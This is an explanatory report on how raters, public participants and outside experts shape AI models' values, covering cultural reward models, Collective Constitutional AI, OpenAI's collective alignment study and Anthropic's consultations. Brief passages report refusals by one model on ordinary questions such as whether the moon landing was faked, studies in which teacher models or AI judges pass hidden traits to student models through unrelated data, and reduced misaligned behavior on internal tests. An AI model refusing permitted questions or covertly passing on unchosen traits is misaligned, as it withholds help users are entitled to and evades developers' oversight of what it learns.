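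*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) took a reward model trained on global preferences and trained it further on individual countries' preferences. The country versions did better than the global one, as expected if national differences can be learned. Training only on the choices where a country disagreed with the global preference worked slightly worse on average than using all of its choices. Giving some choices more weight than others improved the results in six of seven countries.

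A smaller set of ratings from a country can produce a better model of its values than a larger one. *PLURAL* (2026) compares its own dataset with the part of Community Alignment in which people chose what to ask. PLURAL gave better results with fewer examples. It had 18,096 for India and 18,157 for Brazil, while the Community Alignment data had 53,988 and 32,648. The options people choose between may matter more than the number of examples.

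### Whether raters' traits pass through neutral conversations

In all these experiments, the training data contained some direct information about the preferences being tested. More worryingly, a model could learn raters' national or political outlook from their choices on unrelated subjects. Someone's choice between two recipes, for example, might contain subtle clues about their opinions on immigration.

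Researchers at Stanford looked for such an effect with raters from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. They tuned four copies of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, one for each country, using DPO (β = 0.1) on about 600 pairs of answers per country. The pairs came from PRISM conversations in which participants hadn't been asked to discuss values or controversial subjects. The researchers then compared each copy's answers to international poll questions with public opinion in the four countries.

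The copies didn't reliably move toward opinion in their raters' countries. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the US and UK copies were slightly closer to opinion in their raters' countries than to opinion elsewhere, by 0.022 and 0.021. The Chilean and Mexican copies were further from opinion in their raters' countries, by 0.033 and 0.016. All four differences were compatible with zero. Every copy was closer to US and UK opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion, which suggests that the original model's leanings outweighed anything the copies learned from the raters.

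The two copies' texts showed small signs of a difference in style. The US copy's had more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the UK copy's had more questions. But these were the only reliable differences among 22 features. If the features were independent, chance alone would produce three or more such differences about one time in ten. A classifier told the two copies' texts apart with 52.7% accuracy, which is no better than guessing given how much its accuracy varied.

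This null result doesn't rule out a weaker effect. The model was tiny, the training sets were small, and the Chilean and Mexican copies were tested on fewer poll questions than the other two. The researchers also compared countries, so they could have missed the influence of raters' politics or religion within a country.

Traits pass between AI models more easily. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), researchers told "teacher" models to love a particular animal and had them paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. They then trained "student" models on the paraphrases. Students whose teacher had been told to love dolphins were 19.1 percentage points more likely to name dolphins as their favorite animal than students of ordinary teachers. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles and only two to three points for elephants and wolves. The effect for owls was not significant.

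*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an AI judge's scores can also pass hidden traits to the student model being trained. In one version of the experiment, the judge was a copy of the student, instructed to love being, for example, rude or polite. Such a judge has much more in common with the student than any human rater does, which may be why its traits transfer more easily. Companies that use their own models as judges could therefore pass on traits that nobody chose, even if human raters' choices about neutral subjects have no such effect.

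## What changed when companies widened the range of contributors

Companies have also asked outsiders to help decide what a model's principles should be. This may give outsiders more influence than rating answers would, where AI models do much of the rating. But outsiders can change the wording of a specification without changing the model trained on it, so the most useful evidence comes from cases in which somebody compared the resulting models.

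### Principles chosen by 1,002 Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked members of the American public to help write a constitution for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how one model was trained on the public's constitution and another on the constitution Anthropic was then using for Claude.

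The 1,002 participants matched the US adult population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers couldn't match them by race because their survey company didn't track it, and they set no quotas for politics or religion. They also filtered out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, since pilots without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023 only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded roughly two in five adults.

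Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers started with 21 statements, seven of them taken from ideas in Anthropic's constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they thought a constitution couldn't achieve, which left 275 statements. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the chatbot had no way to report anything. That was reasonable in 2023, but it removed a contested moral question from the vote, and that question has become practical now that some models can send messages.

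To choose among the 275, the team sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, one about twice the size of the other. Each statement's score was

score = share of group A who agreed × share of group B who agreed

The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, as many as Anthropic's constitution contained. In effect, a statement needed a score of about 0.723. These invented examples show how the rule works:

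| Group A agrees | Group B agrees | All participants agree | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 93% | 0.86 | Yes |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |
| 100% | 60% | 86% | 0.60 | No |
| 90% | 30% | 69% | 0.27 | No |

The second and third statements have the same overall support, but the third fails because the smaller group is divided over it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a May 2026 paper, objects that the collective process involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring rule addresses part of that objection, since no statement could pass unless at least 72% of each group agreed. But it protects only the two groups the software found. If a religious minority made up 14% of each group and every member rejected a statement that everyone else accepted, the statement would score 0.74 and pass.

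The rule also keeps most disagreement out of the constitution. More than half of the 275 statements failed to meet it, and those that divided the two groups were the least likely to pass. The public's constitution therefore contains views that most groups of Americans already shared, so it is a poor test of whether contributors with different politics would produce a politically different model.

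### How the public's principles changed the model

The public constitution and Anthropic's shared roughly half their concepts. The public constitution gave more weight to objectivity, impartiality, and answers that are easy to understand and suitable for people with disabilities. More than half of its principles described behavior to adopt, such as being friendly, while Anthropic's more often described behavior to avoid.

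Huang and colleagues trained the two models on the same data, with the same settings and even the same random seed, so only the constitution differed. This is a cleaner comparison than most experiments on raters can offer. The models came out very similar in ability:

| Measure | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
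| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

Elo scores, which come from chess, convert a gap between two players into a probability of winning. A gap of 22 points means that raters would prefer the model trained on Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time. The difference was only just statistically significant. (The paper's table labels this row "harmfulness", but its text treats a higher score as better.)

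The clearest change was in social bias. The researchers measured it with BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes to answer questions that the given information can't settle. The model trained on the public's constitution was less biased on all nine social dimensions, and the drop was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility.

The public's constitution did not measurably change which political side the model was closer to, but it moved the model's answers to the OpinionQA poll questions two to three percentage points further from those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model declined to give an opinion more often. Declining more often could also have helped it on BBQ, where the right answer is that nobody can tell.

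A representative sample of Americans produced a model whose answers were less like Americans' own. This could be what they wanted, since a person who strongly opposes abortion may still want a chatbot to stay out of the argument. If many people feel that way, a model's resemblance to public opinion is a bad measure of whether it follows the public's wishes.

The political lean might have stayed the same for at least two other reasons. The scoring rule had removed most of the statements on which a conservative sample would differ from Anthropic's staff. Both models also had the same pretraining and the same human feedback on helpfulness, either of which could have set their politics before the constitution had any effect.

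The researchers also compared the models' written answers. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why it was real, while the other model declined to answer. The public's model also advised against legalizing murder, a question the other model refused to engage with. Two of the researchers had designed the prompts to bring out differences, so these examples don't show how often an ordinary user would notice one.

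Not every difference can be credited to the public's values. Anthropic's constitution repeated some ideas, using the word "harmless" six times, while the researchers removed repetition from the public's version. That alone might explain the small gap in harmlessness. Positive wording might explain why one model was more willing to engage. A fairer test would have staff submit and vote on statements in Polis too, and then apply the same editing to both sets. Training a third model on the principles of another 1,000 Americans would show how much of the difference came from which people were sampled.

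The team also did not directly measure whether either model obeyed its constitution. In early 2025, *C3AI*, a paper on writing and evaluating such constitutions, still called it an open question how far a model follows any specific principle.

### Rankings from people in 19 countries

OpenAI, by contrast, never showed participants its rules. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries and originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States. All had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language.

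Each participant ranked four answers to each of between five and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably want different behavior, and explained their rankings. One answer came from GPT-4o, and OpenAI generated the other three to represent different realistic opinions. This avoids some of the sameness that Zhang and colleagues found when a model answers the same prompt several times.

OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, read the Model Spec and rank the same answers. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

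If the 80% figure counts pairs of answers, random guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's raters in 2022 agreed with one another only 73–77% of the time, though on a different task, so 80% may be close to the most any single ranking could achieve.

Participants might have agreed with GPT-5's preferences more than with the Spec. As OpenAI acknowledges, GPT-5, which ranked the answers, had already learned from human preferences, and this probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. OpenAI could check by having the model rank the answers again without the Spec. If agreement stayed near 80%, the original figure would be weak evidence of agreement with the Spec itself.

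OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into new wording. In one, a reasoning model proposed edits and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed edits, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automatic method missed, such as participants' concern about indirect signs that a user was suicidal. Neither method included asking participants whether they wanted the proposed changes.

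OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred others and set some aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the update concerned guidelines on political content. In some cases, participants wanted something the Spec's principles already supported, so the proposal only clarified unclear wording. OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to its highest-ranking rules.

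The study measured how well a text matched people's preferences, but it did not compare a model trained on the old text with one trained on the new. Guo and Wolfe (2026) later released a set of tests for how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec, but a model can improve on such tests for many reasons unrelated to the public's edits. Because OpenAI published the participants' rankings, outsiders could run older and newer models on the same prompts and see whether the answers moved toward what people preferred. They would still have to separate the effect of the edits from the effects of everything else that changed between the models.

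### Public input into the 2026 specifications

OpenAI presented the 2025 study as a first step. Early that year, it was already running pilot studies with around 1,000 people. In March 2026, the company said in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it was investing in collective alignment "to help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves.

There is little sign that a similar study shaped the large revision of October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces five underlying values, including harm minimization and human agency. Newsroom America's summary of the announcement, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), mentions learning from research, real-world use and feedback, but no survey or panel. OpenAI may have used earlier public input without saying so. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*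 (2026) reports that the company published the text and then asked the public where they disagreed with it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in the blog review *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice, but objects that OpenAI demoted the instruction to "love humanity" as though it were a matter of style. Outsiders might have had opinions on this change, since a priest and a product manager could easily disagree about whether a model should love humanity.

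In September 2026, Microsoft opened a public consultation on a draft code of conduct for its models (Microsoft AI, *Humanist AI in practice*, 2026). The 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026), so it is too early to look for an effect on them. An open consultation also draws responses mainly from people who care enough to write in, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI recruited their samples.

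### Anthropic's meetings with religious and cultural groups

In 2026 Anthropic sought out people for their expertise in ethics and moral traditions. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes meetings with clergy, academics, ethicists and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company says it wants to learn how good character forms and what keeps it steady under pressure, not to align Claude with any one tradition. It hopes the conversations might inform Claude's constitution, training and tests.

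Anthropic describes one experiment that came out of these talks. Scholars of neuroscience and character formation had discussed how a mentor can act as an outside conscience for someone under pressure to betray their values. Anthropic's researchers then gave Claude a tool it could call during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to call it just before consequential actions, often noting that it had a conflict of interest. Misaligned behavior was markedly less common on several internal tests when the tool was built into Claude's decision process, though Anthropic gave no figures.

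The experiment tests a technique that outsiders inspired. It doesn't test a change in whose values Claude holds, because the tool reminded Claude of commitments Anthropic had already given it. A secular engineer might have suggested the same tool, and it would presumably work as well for a model with quite different commitments. Anthropic also doesn't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing. Testing a tool that returned only "take a moment before you continue" would help separate the two.

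To find out whether the meetings changed Claude's values, Anthropic would need to identify a passage that the meetings led it to add to the constitution, and train models with and without that passage. Religion would be an obvious subject to try, because Wingate and colleagues found that models rarely mention it in everyday advice. Anthropic could use their 150 questions to test whether a new passage changed that.

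The one attendee's account in Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026), an Associated Press report, suggests that participants found the meetings worthwhile. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher who leads an initiative on ethics and AI at the University of Notre Dame, attended a meeting that included Christians from different denominations. She was impressed by how rigorously Anthropic engaged with religion, in contrast to her conversations with other technology companies, and compared the company's culture to "a good college campus". Her account is good evidence that staff listened carefully, but a participant can't tell from a meeting what happens to the model afterwards.

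Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, doubts the premise. He told the Associated Press that many people think of religion as a rule book, a view that best fits religions with scriptures, in practice the Abrahamic ones (Judaism, Christianity and Islam). A company that tries to extract moral principles from every religion would leave out doctrine, ritual and relationships. It may also favor the Abrahamic traditions and distort others that don't see themselves mainly as systems of ethics.

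His objection applies most directly to Sam Altman's remark that ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". A company can average people's ratings of an answer, but it can't average a duty to keep the Sabbath with the absence of that duty. The objection applies less to Anthropic's stated interest in how character forms, because that interest covers traditions' practices as well as their principles. Even so, the experiment turned an idea about the relationship between a person and a trusted mentor into a short text.

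### Arguments over wider participation

The usual argument for bringing in outsiders is about legitimacy, the right to make decisions that affect other people. In a survey of 51,993 Americans, Anthropic (2026) found that only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The question was about AI in general and didn't mention a model's values. The survey also supports consulting specialists, since 43% trusted independent experts, about twice as many as trusted any level of government.

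On this view, a fair procedure has value even if it produces the same model. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that developers should look for principles that people widely consider fair rather than try to find the true moral theory. People who lose a vote may accept the outcome because they had an equal say.

Someone more interested in results could reply that the Anthropic experiment took a lot of work to produce a model with nearly the same abilities and the same political lean. The 50% overlap between the constitutions supports either side, because it suggests that a small team of developers can anticipate much of what the public wants but will miss some things the public would have included, such as accessibility. The drop in bias is a reason to think that at least some of these omissions matter.

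Another argument for including outsiders doesn't depend on the public being wiser than the staff. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical*, Olah (2026) told an audience at the Vatican that every leading lab works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing, including commercial pressure, geopolitics and pride. He called for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". If he is right, hiring better people or writing a better specification won't be enough, because insiders with excellent values would still face those incentives.

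But Olah's critics from outside can only persuade. In Coyne's terms, outsiders have authority when a company agrees to accept their decision even if its staff disagree. Huang and colleagues came closest to this, since votes determined most of the public's constitution, but only for one experimental model. OpenAI kept the final decision for its own review, and Anthropic's religious guests offered advice. A company that calls any of this "democratic" overstates how much authority it has given up. Companies do have a respectable reason for holding back, since they remain responsible, legally and otherwise, for what their models do.

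Companies also decide whom to ask and what to ask them. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project wrote the first statements and removed those they considered irrelevant. OpenAI chose the prompts. These choices can matter more than the votes, because participants can't rank an answer they never see. A company could also avoid criticism by inviting only people who were unlikely to object to the result. Huang and colleagues published the votes and OpenAI published the rankings, so anyone can reanalyze them. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic hasn't listed the traditions represented at its 2026 meetings, so outsiders can't check who was missing.

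The hardest disagreements are over safety and accuracy. A person who ranks a single answer may see no harm in a political message tailored to one voter, but a model could write millions of them. OpenAI gives this as a reason for not adopting participants' preferences wholesale. It also notes that participants judged erotica without having to weigh children's safety or users' emotional reliance on the model. These are fair objections to relying on quick reactions, but they are a weaker case against consulting people at all, because a panel that heard the evidence and debated it for a few days could consider the same risks that the staff did.

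A similar worry about accuracy is that a public with mistaken beliefs will ask for a model that shares them. The moon-landing answers are evidence against this, because people who asked for objectivity got a model that was more willing to state a well-established fact. The worry is better founded when the public judges particular cases than when it chooses general principles, since almost everyone favors objectivity as a principle but not when it counts against something they believe.

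A related weakness of general principles is that people can agree on them without agreeing on what to do when they conflict. Mowshowitz writes that few people would object to any of the five values in OpenAI's new Spec, but that the values often conflict, so the Spec is necessarily about trade-offs. Huang and colleagues didn't ask participants how to resolve conflicts between principles and left that to the model. OpenAI's participants did judge particular cases, but the company looked for preferences that most of them shared. Both projects therefore collected points of agreement, while the most important differences between developers and the public are likely to be in cases where people disagree. OpenAI suggests that future work could produce several default behaviors for people with different values, which would at least provide a way to accommodate those disagreements.

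### Hiring people with different viewpoints

None of these exercises changed who worked at the companies. A company could instead hire people with a wider range of political and religious views to work on the specification every day. Employees see early drafts, know what training can achieve, and can object before a decision is final, whereas survey participants usually see a question only after staff have framed it.

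Hiring also has drawbacks. Employees are subject to the incentives Olah describes, and a religious or conservative engineer who does well in interviews may resemble her new colleagues in most other ways. OpenAI's 2022 test for raters shows how easily selecting for good judgment can turn into selecting for agreement.

None of the projects described here measured how hiring for varied viewpoints affects a model. Huang and colleagues' design would be suitable for measuring this. A company could give the same brief to two small teams of staff, one typical of the company and one chosen for its range of views, and train a copy of the same model on each team's constitution. It would need several teams of each kind, because a constitution written by five people may depend more on the particular individuals than on the range of their views. The tests should concentrate on contested questions. The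 teams should also record their disagreements, because a varied team that deletes every disputed passage could end up with much the same text as a team that never had those disputes.
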